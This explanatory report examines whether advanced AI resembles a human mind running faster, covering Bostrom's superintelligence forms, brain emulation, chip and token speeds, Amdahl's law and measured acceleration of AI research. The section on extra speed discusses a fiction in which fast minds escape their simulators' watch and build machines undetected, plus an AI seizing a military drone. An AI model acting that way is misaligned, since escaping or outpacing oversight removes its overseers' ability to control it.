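# Is machine intelligence like a smart human working at computer speed?

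## The idea of a human mind run at computer speed

People who forecast artificial intelligence often describe a general machine intelligence as, for practical purposes, a capable human mind run faster. This report calls that claim the fast-human description. It is easy to use because most of us have some idea of what a good engineer or biologist gets done in a year, and we can divide the time by ten or a thousand. Writers apply the description to three different things: brain emulations, which are programs copied from human brains and do not yet exist; today's AI systems; and whatever more powerful systems come after them. How well it fits depends a good deal on which of these a writer has in mind.

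### Bostrom's three forms and Amodei's country

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the description its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly exceed ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions. Only the first, a speed superintelligence, matches the idea of a fast human, because it "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

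The three forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching together find it only a little sooner than one would. Collectives do well when a job splits into parts, but the need to communicate slows them down. Quality is harder to picture, and Bostrom compares it to the gap between other animals and humans. He also thought that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three could do the same things in the long run.

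Contributors to a mailing list were already using the idea in 1998, before the book came out. Their *FAQ* uses the term "weak superintelligence" for a human-like brain running at an accelerated clock speed. At a thousand times the normal rate, such a brain would see the world slow down a thousandfold and could think a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period. They reserved "strong superintelligence" for an intellect that is also better in kind.

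Most people now encounter this idea in the version given by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he avoids the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and instead describes "powerful AI", a model that is probably similar in form to current ones but smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

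In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and gave the country a population of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The press simplified this to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei's description includes all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. The copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and millions of them cooperate as a collective. They also have superior quality, though in a milder form than Bostrom's. No human outdoes Nobel laureates in biology, mathematics and programming at once, but nothing in Amodei's definition requires thoughts that people cannot have. The phrase therefore supports the fast-human description less than it seems to, because much of the country's power comes from the number of copies. Just one of the 50 million copies would be like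 a very able person who does ten years' work in a year, or perhaps a hundred.

The speed figure is based only on reading and writing speeds. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei explains that the systems of the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in maybe 20, which he puts at 10 to 100 times the human rate. This does not measure how fast such a system thinks. The 2026 essay is less precise. In a single sentence, Amodei writes that AI systems operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. He does not claim the comparison is exact, and he grants that the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives.

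Writers also assume different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is far below a Nobel laureate. It uses "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A fast median human would lead to very different forecasts from a fast human at Amodei's level.

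### Whole brain emulation

The description of a machine as a fast human would be nearly literal for a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that copies the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how to create one by scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on suitable hardware.

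Their roadmap turns on a distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, and an emulation reproduces the inner causes as well. In their notation, a system has a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, given some input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). It also produces an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). Now take a second system with its own state X, its own rule F and its own way of producing outputs. It simulates the first if, from a matching starting state, the same inputs lead to the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, once we have paired off the states of the two systems one to one. (Brains are probably too chaotic to meet this standard strictly, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer one, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.)

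These equations don't specify how many seconds pass between t and t+1, so Sandberg and Bostrom can allow a successful emulation to run at a different speed from the original. Running the same steps on faster hardware produces, by construction, the same mind at a higher speed.

On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, the builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but they would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. This assumes scale separation, which means that the physics below some level of detail makes no difference to what happens above it. If there is no such level, the project fails. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that the right level lay between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them.

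In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that brain emulation works and describes the society that would follow. An emulation, or "em", has the mental habits and style of the person whose brain was copied. Brains remain poorly understood in this scenario, so nobody can make more than a few useful changes to an em. Hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, and the typical em is a "kilo-em", which runs at 1,000 times human speed. Ems also keep human weaknesses. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. A kilo-em would go through three hundred years of experience in about 110 days.

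All of this depends on the scan and the cell models. Hanson told Gizmodo that if they are good enough, the whole model must behave like the original brain, but at present they are not good enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method can yet record the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once in any species.

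Work on the fruit fly shows how far brain emulation has come. Eon Systems announced in early 2026 that it had connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. In September, after the release of a new wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess or fit these. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's 140,000,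 based on figures in *Research Report* (2025), the online companion to the work of Zanichelli and colleagues. Max Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer in the next few decades, but rules out the next few years.

### How a language model works

Developers make the AI systems of late 2026 without scanning a brain. They build the leading ones around a language model, a neural network that they train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and act.

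The network is a very long calculation that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. Its output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. Before training begins, software splits the training text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is somewhat shorter than an English word on average, because a common word may be a single token while a rare one may be several.

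During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.6 if that probability was 20 percent, and about 0.1 if it was 90 percent. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the penalty, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. It does this over trillions of tokens, most of them written by people.

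This stage, pre-training, produces a network that can continue almost any text plausibly. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and have it attempt tasks such as programming problems, then adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They do not choose the value of each weight or decide what it is for. Amodei compares the process to growing something rather than building it.

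Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. To answer a question, the model takes in the text as tokens, computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. Models that "reason" write out many tokens of working before they answer. Models that act as agents write commands, which other software carries out, returning the results as more text. All of this text has to fit within the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. A model can pick up a new fact or even a new method from text in the window, but only temporarily. Amodei distinguishes this in-context learning from training, which changes the weights.

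So any likeness a language model has to a person comes from the text it is trained on. The likeness may be considerable. Amodei holds that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations and "personas" from pre-training, and predicting what a physicist will write next must be easier for a system that can do some physics. But no step of training compares the network's internal workings with those of a brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, training rewards matching outputs, and F can be anything that produces them.

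### Four claims in one description

Someone who calls a machine a fast human is making at least four claims:

1. The machine's steps are faster than a person's by some stable factor.
2. It can think what a human could think given enough time.
3. It reasons by similar steps.
4. No other difference matters much.

A machine can have speed or human-like thinking without the other. Hanson's book also describes the "milli-em", an emulation that thinks what a person thinks, and in the same way, but at a thousandth of human speed. A pocket calculator is extremely fast but has almost nothing in common with a human mind.

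An emulation has one stable speedup factor because every part of it speeds up together, but a language model may not. In Amodei's footnote, reading a page is about ten times as fast as writing one. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds, which is thousands of times faster than a human reader. A forecaster who divides a project's length by the machine's speed has to choose which of these speeds to use, and the choice depends on the work involved.

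The claim about range has two parts. The first, from Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence, is that the machine can do everything a human intellect can do. The second, which users of the fast-human description tend to add without noticing, is that a person with enough time could do everything the machine can do. Either part could be false. A system might solve hard problems in mathematics and still fail at something most adults manage. It might also have thoughts that humans could not reach in any amount of time, much as a speeded-up dog, in Vernor Vinge's comparison, would still be a dog.

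By definition, an emulation reasons in steps similar to a human's. Whether language models do too is an empirical question, and how they are made does little to settle it. The comparison with a fast human also assumes that no other differences matter, including differences in memory, learning, having a body, and being easy to copy. This assumption is the easiest to accept without thinking, because nobody states it. It is questionable even for emulations, since an employer could train one and then make a million copies, which is not the same as having one fast worker.

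The description can be useful even if it isn't true of a machine's insides. Someone playing against a chess program is right to expect it to take an undefended queen, as a strong human player would, even though the program chooses its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Many forecasts only need to predict behavior in this way. If a language model delivers the software a good engineer would have delivered, in a hundredth of the time, the customer has little reason to care how the model produced it.

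It is hard to know how far a language model's resemblance to a human mind extends. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a model trained on one person's diary, which would reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. Commercial models train on vastly more than a diary, which narrows the gap but does not remove the reason for it. The evidence that they behave like capable people comes from tasks that people have set and can check, whereas the most important forecasts concern tasks that nobody has yet done.

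## How much faster machines think

The best-known argument that machines could think far faster than people compares transistors with neurons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explain it at more length in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. A transistor, the tiny switch from which engineers build chips, can turn on and off about a billion times a second. Even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. Suppose that a chip needs a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. Then:

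1,000,000,000 switches a second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 1,000,000 spikes' worth of work a second

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 times the speed of the neuron

At that rate a mind would get through a working year of 2,000 hours in 12 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about how quickly a machine could in principle do the abstract work of human-style thinking, not how many transistor operations it would take to simulate a real neuron with all its chemistry. They use modern transistors as a lower bound on what physics allows. They start with a crude brain in which every neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits work out which neurons fire next. This device would run at the full speed of its transistors, but they doubt that it could do what a brain does, and with fixed circuits it could not learn. So they allow hundreds of transistors to represent the state of one neuron, and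 let those transistors change a thousand times in a row during each spike, which they regard as generous.

The thousand steps cover only the passing on of a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further steps in sequence, because biology tends to do things in parallel. This is a guess, though a reasonable one. The argument also puts no limit on how many transistors work side by side, so it can't be used to estimate what the machine would cost. It applies most naturally to a whole brain emulation or to some future system with circuits of its own, and no existing AI system works this way.

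### The time it takes to produce a token

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, had already argued against a simpler version of the argument, which divides the billion-a-second clock rate of an AI chip by the firing rate of the brain. Erdil objects that nothing useful happens in one tick of the clock. On Nvidia's A100, then a common AI chip, fetching a number from the nearest shared store of memory took about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest took 200 to 350. A language model spends most of its time on matrix multiplication, which combines a list of numbers with a large grid of weights. Each multiplication took the A100 at least about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one that used the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds.

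A large model chains many of these together. Erdil assumes about 100 layers with two multiplications each, where every multiplication has to wait for the one before:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

At the usual rate of about three words to four tokens, 50 tokens a second is about 37 words a second. Most adults read about four words a second, so Erdil understated the difference, which is roughly ninefold, when he called this "not too far from human reading speed".

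Erdil's second argument is about quality. A common estimate puts the brain's computing at about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A language model in 2024 used between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so a brain's worth of computing could have run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. In the discussion below the post, he softened this and said that AIs can think faster than humans, but not ten million times faster. One reader objected that the 10^15 figure describes what goes on inside a brain, and that some other process might reach the same results with far less computing.

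Most of Erdil's case holds as a description of how language models run, but it does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who were asking what transistors could do if arranged for the purpose. An engineer who works on AI chips addressed that question in the comments. Today's chips have a limited number of multiplying units and reuse them constantly. A machine with a separate unit for each of the 175 billion weights in a model the size of GPT-3.5 could process a whole layer at once, and the engineer estimates it would run one to two million times faster than a brain. It would also need about 310,000 times the silicon of one Nvidia H100.

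Erdil replied that a chip with 10^15 such units would cover about two square kilometers, and that light could not cross it fast enough to keep the clock rate up. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. Thousands of smaller chips, joined by optical links, could each handle part of a layer and pass the result along. But he thought nobody would build this machine soon, because running many slower jobs on the same silicon is more profitable. Another reader pointed out that a processor gives off around 1,000 watts per cubic centimeter and a brain about a hundredth of a watt. This suggests that engineers could run brain-like computations at a much higher power density than biology does, and so faster, though it doesn't show how much faster.

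Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second was for running the chip economically. If each of the 200 multiplications took the minimum 4.5 microseconds instead of 100, together they would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. To reach that speed, an operator would have to spread the model over many chips and leave most of their capacity idle. Some companies were already selling speeds of that order. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls demonstrating Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, at 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips in October 2024.

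### Speeds in late 2026

The leading models still run at close to 50 tokens a second by default. In independent tests, Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Chips have improved a great deal since the A100, so the companies have probably used most of the gain to run bigger models and serve more customers.

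Customers can pay for more speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a fast mode runs that model up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. Anthropic's technical guide, *Fast mode*, states that the model and its abilities are unchanged, and that the text comes out faster but does not start sooner. OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a similar increase.

Specialized chips increase speed much further. A chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory for every token, and Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* explains that this reading limits speed more than the arithmetic does. One remedy is to build the memory into the chip itself, as in a system Amazon previewed at the start of December 2026. According to Amazon's figures, reported in Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, the company's own programming model, Ergo, generates just over 400 tokens a second on its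 ordinary AI chip and up to 2,200 with the new one added.

The largest companies' models are getting faster too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, could produce up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI has since extended the mode to GPT-6 Astra. Digital Today reported that Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, reached 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. A 500-token answer to a 10,000-token question took 5.6 seconds in total on those chips, compared with 163.7 seconds on the developer's own service.

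The same model can run at speeds that differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on the chips and the price. A forecaster could defend any single speed for "AI" in late 2026 from about 50 to about 2,000 tokens a second. All of these are far below the speed of the engineer's million-fold machine.

### Serial speed and throughput

Speed can mean either serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is how quickly a system completes steps that depend on one another. Throughput is how much work it completes per second when it runs many tasks side by side. A chip that has read a model's weights to produce one user's next token can use them for other users' tokens too. If it serves a hundred people in Erdil's 20 milliseconds, its throughput is 5,000 tokens a second, but each person still gets 50. Someone who wants a hundred unrelated letters can use all 5,000, while a long proof in which each line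 depends on the last still gets written at 50 tokens a second.

Chip designers usually have to trade speed against energy efficiency, but *The 'Need for Speed' in AI Inference* (Parekh, 2026) describes a new OpenAI chip that improves both. The chip produces over 700 tokens a second for each user on the open model DeepSeek R1, and does more work per unit of power than the Nvidia, AMD and Google chips that outside analysts had tested.

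Throughput is growing quickly. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of all AI chips sold, measured for running AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch's index counts how many requests a chip can handle at once when each comes with a long stretch of earlier text, so the total could grow this much while a user still waits just as long for any one answer. The index also measures potential capacity. When Epoch checked it on one model, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half of the calculated figure.

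Erdil prefers to measure machine thinking by throughput. He argues that if the world's AIs did more arithmetic than eight billion brains, their thinking would be faster than ours in an important sense. That sense is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to his speed superintelligence. The description of machine intelligence as a fast human depends on serial speed rather than throughput.

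### Quality costs time

Tokens per second also does not measure how many tokens a task needs. OpenAI lets customers choose from five effort settings for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis tested them all. The model produced tokens at almost the same rate at every setting. At the lowest setting, it took 3.1 minutes per task and scored 43 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. At the middle setting, it took 6.6 minutes and scored 52, and at the highest, it took 19.2 minutes and scored 57. The wait before the first word of an answer rose from 3 seconds to 200. At 45 tokens a second, the model can produce about 9,000 tokens of reasoning in 200 seconds, which would take a fast typist nearly two hours to type.

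Other models behave similarly. In Artificial Analysis' *Google* listing, which covers the models available through Google's cloud, Claude Opus 5.5's score rises from 35 in 3 minutes to 59 in about 25 minutes.

A model can also finish a job sooner while producing tokens more slowly. OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol produces roughly 54 tokens a second at standard speed, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra. But in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a simulated test of using a computer, compared with about 75 for Sol, and succeeded more often.

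Another way to get speed is to use a smaller model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a cut-down programming model that ran at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Erdil thinks such comparisons make "thinking speed" nearly useless as a single number, since by the same logic a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. A better rule, suggested by one of his readers, is to compare two systems only on tasks that both can do, and to concentrate on the harder ones. If a system cannot solve a problem, it is neither faster nor slower at it. By that rule, the reader put the language models of 2024 at 10 to 100 times human speed.

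Machines may still be slower than people at the hardest tasks. Erdil gives the example of chess in 1997, when a program on a home computer needed vastly more time than the best players to match them. Another commenter noted that when both sides have days for each move, the extra time had historically helped the human more, because people concentrate on the few lines worth examining.

### How fast people are

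Human speed also depends on what we time. A quick typist writes one or two words a second, while people speak at about two and a half and read silently at about four. GPT-6 Astra's 45 tokens a second is about 34 words, which is about 13 times as fast as speech and 17 to 34 times as fast as quick typing. Both comparisons fall within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times. At 2,200 tokens a second, Ergo would produce about 1,650 words a second.

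Inner speech is harder to time. In 1990, the psychologist Rodney Korba asked people to solve short verbal problems in their heads and then spell out what they had said to themselves. He estimated that their inner speech was equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute, or about 67 a second. That is twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra writes, but it counts the words needed to spell the thoughts out in full. Most of those words probably never went through people's minds, because people abbreviate heavily when they talk to themselves. Much thinking doesn't seem to use words at all.

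The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated the information rate of human behavior at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, for a total of 10 bits a second. They obtained similar figures for other skills, such as memorizing a scrambled Rubik's cube. The senses take in far more, about a billion bits a second. *Ultra Instinct*, a blog post from an engineer at the robot maker 1X, equates 10 bits a second with one token a second, assuming a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. But the text a model writes is predictable too. At Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit per letter, a token of about four letters carries around 4 bits, so GPT-6 Astra writes at something like 180 bits a second, or 18 times the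 human figure.

It isn't obvious that Zheng and Meister's number measures thinking speed. The typist is also balancing on a chair, moving ten fingers along precise paths and correcting small errors, but the calculation leaves this out because it doesn't change the text. If we counted the control of every muscle, the total would be far higher. The total also depends on which alternatives we assume a person was choosing between. People can also do a lot of thinking while producing little output. A chess player may think for ten minutes before choosing one of thirty legal moves, and the move conveys only about 5 bits. The number is a fair estimate of how quickly people turn deliberate choices into actions, but dividing a computer's bit rate by it would not give a ratio of thinking speeds.

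### Four tasks compared

Timing particular jobs is more informative. The human times below are rough assumptions for a competent adult, and the machine times mostly follow from the speeds already given.

| Task | Person | Machine | Machine's speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two nine-digit numbers | 5 minutes on paper | About a nanosecond for a processor | About 300 billion times faster |
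| The same, by a language model writing out 200 tokens of working | 5 minutes on paper | 4.4 seconds | About 70 times faster |
| Draft a 500-word page | 1 hour | 15 seconds | About 240 times faster |
| The same, with 200 seconds of reasoning first | 1 hour | 3.6 minutes | About 17 times faster |
| Begin a reply in spoken conversation | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 to 1 second for a voice model | 2.5 to 5 times slower |
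| Load a dishwasher | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, for a robot with hands as quick as ours | The same |

The first two rows describe the same calculation. A processor multiplies directly in its circuits, while a language model that works through the steps has to write them out token by token, performing billions of multiplications for each digit. In practice, the model would write a short command and have other software do the calculation, and writing the command would take nearly all of the time.

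The model's advantage in writing a page depends on how much thought the page needs. GPT-6 Astra spends the 200 seconds on Artificial Analysis' test questions at its highest setting, and an ordinary letter would need much less. Ergo, running on Amazon's fast system, would write 670 tokens in about a third of a second, or about 12,000 times as fast as a person, though it is a programming model and might not write a good letter.

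People respond faster than machines in conversation. According to *Ultra Instinct*, people switch turns at a rate of 5 to 10 times a second, while voice products such as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode took half a second to a second to respond after the user stopped talking. People can respond so quickly partly because they prepare their reply while the other person is still speaking. Some models are faster than those voice products. The quickest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a very small model, starts answering a typed question in 0.19 seconds. But GPT-6 Astra, a leading model that reasons before it answers, takes 3 seconds at its lowest setting and more than three minutes at its highest.

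A robot cannot finish loading a dishwasher faster than it can move the plates. *Ultra Instinct* estimates that people make about ten decisions a second about where to look and where to put their hands and feet. A model that needs half a second to respond cannot keep up with that, let alone catch a slipping glass. A faster model would fix the reaction time but would not speed up the robot's arms, and robots have mostly been slower than people at this sort of work.

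A whole brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a person would speed up the first three tasks by the same factor, as the fast-human description predicts. It would multiply the two numbers in 0.03 seconds and draft the page in 0.36 seconds, and it could begin a reply within 20 microseconds. But an ordinary processor would multiply the numbers about 30 million times faster than the emulation, and with the same robot hands the emulation would still need five minutes for the dishes.

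## What extra speed achieves

A mind that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person would not always finish tasks a hundred times sooner, because some tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, also depend on how fast objects can be moved. Several writers on AI risk think the advantage would still be overwhelming, and have looked for ways to help people picture it.

### The world in slow motion

People often asked Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, for a single story of how AI could go badly wrong, but when he told one, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. He now starts with a slow-motion film by the artist Adam Magyar, shot from a train arriving at a station, in which the people waiting on the platform look almost like statues. Critch then asks the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than we do, so that one of our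 years is ten million years for them and we seem about as quick as plants.

Transistors are ten million times as fast as neurons, but no existing AI comes near that advantage over human thought. At that speed, a one-second wave of the hand would seem to last 116 days. Magyar's film slows events only about 26 times, according to one of Critch's readers, who calculated the figure from the frame rate. That is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 for reading and writing, so the film is a better picture of the systems of late 2026 than of the ones Critch had in mind. Another reader worried that the film would teach people to think of AI as a faster human, and so hide the ways in which AI might understand the world differently.

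Even a modest speedup would help in ordinary situations such as conversation, where a fast mind could consider each sentence from several angles and look up facts before the other person noticed a pause. At a thousand times human speed, it could hold hundreds of conversations at once by switching between them, and still give each as much thought as a person would.

Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008) is told from the point of view of the faster minds. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness in a pattern. People work out that the pattern encodes pictures, that their universe is a simulation, and that the beings running it live far more slowly than they do. Years pass between pictures, while only moments pass outside. People use those years to infer the outside world's physics from a handful of images. They then reach the outsiders' version of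 the internet and arrange to have tiny machines built in the outside world before anyone there suspects anything.

The story makes a good case that a slow jailer can't rely on watching a fast prisoner. But its heroes are also highly intelligent and have a whole civilization's worth of researchers, so they have all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Yudkowsky also decides how much the pictures reveal. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. That might be true, but three frames of an apple fit Newton's theory as well as Einstein's. More thinking time produces more hypotheses, but choosing between them usually takes more observations.

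### Steps that keep their own pace

Several of Critch's readers objected that physical processes would not speed up along with the AI. An AI that took over a military drone could choose targets in an instant, but the drone would still have to fly to them. A moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed, so flying 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, and drones are not built to withstand that.

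Computer designers have a formula for this, which goes back to an argument that the engineer Gene Amdahl made in 1967. Let p be the share of a job's time that goes on steps we can speed up, and let s be how many times faster those steps become. Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole job, S:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a laboratory project that lasts 70 days, of which 63 go on reading, planning and analysis and 7 on waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks 100 times faster gets through the 63 days' work in about 15 hours, but it still has to wait 7 days for the cells. With p = 0.9 and s = 100:

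S = 1/(0.1 + 0.009) = 9.2

If thinking takes up 90 percent of a project's time, a machine that thinks 100 times faster makes the project go about 9 times faster. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would raise that figure only to 9.99, and it could never exceed 10. For the first machine to make the project go 50 times faster, thinking would have to take up 99 percent of the original time. The same limit applies to a whole brain emulation, however faithful the copy.

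Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but a fast thinker would probably change it. With months of subjective time to plan each experiment, it might need half as many, or find a quicker one that answers the same question. A lot of valuable work also needs no laboratory. The law therefore sets a firm ceiling on what fast minds could do only if they would go about the work as we do.

Amodei's 2024 essay lists five things that limit how much extra intelligence helps. The outside world moves at its own speed; cells and animals, for example, take time to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but few new measurements. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. People impose constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible.

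Amdahl's law describes only some of these limits. Slow cells and slow regulators keep part of a project at its old pace, but the project still finishes. Where data is missing or the system is chaotic, extra thinking may never produce the answer. Amodei expects most of the limits, except the laws of physics, to loosen over time as AI finds better experiments and ways around obstacles. He predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speedup from millions of minds that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person, so he evidently thinks much of their extra speed would not make progress faster.

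### Research on AI itself

AI research is a useful test because most of it happens on computers and AI companies have started to publish figures. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But a month later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

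The first figure measures the amount of code written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the increase at 8 times for the second quarter, and warned that this overstated the gain in productivity. The rise from 8 to 45 times in one quarter strengthens that warning, since it's hard to believe that each engineer did more than five times as much useful work. When code takes almost no effort to write, people write more of it, including tests and tools they would once have done without. Measuring speed would require timing the same work in both years.

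METR's figure is about results. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI.

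This estimate has weaknesses too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* lists several, including that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from the public version of the report, so outsiders cannot check it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

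The two numbers have different baselines and measure different things, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. Amdahl's law still shows why a huge gain in one activity can go with a modest gain overall. If AI made one part of the work 45 times faster (s = 45) and the work as a whole 2 times faster (S = 2), then that part used to take about half the time (p = 0.51). This share hardly depends on s. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their own productivity gain at around 12 times, which METR regards as very weak evidence. Using 12 instead of 45 gives 0.55.

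Smaller gains in speed also shrink when only part of the work gets faster. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading company 1.6 times faster, but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of the labor that goes into better algorithms, which also require computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs and more data. Survey responses suggest that gains in speed overstate gains in value. In a METR (2026) survey on AI use at work, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

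At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck because Claude writes so much of the code, and the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks go away (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026)).

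Much of the gain probably comes from running many agents at once, which looks more like a manager hiring a team than one person working faster. At OpenAI, each researcher had agents doing the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day in October, and two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once during busy periods, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

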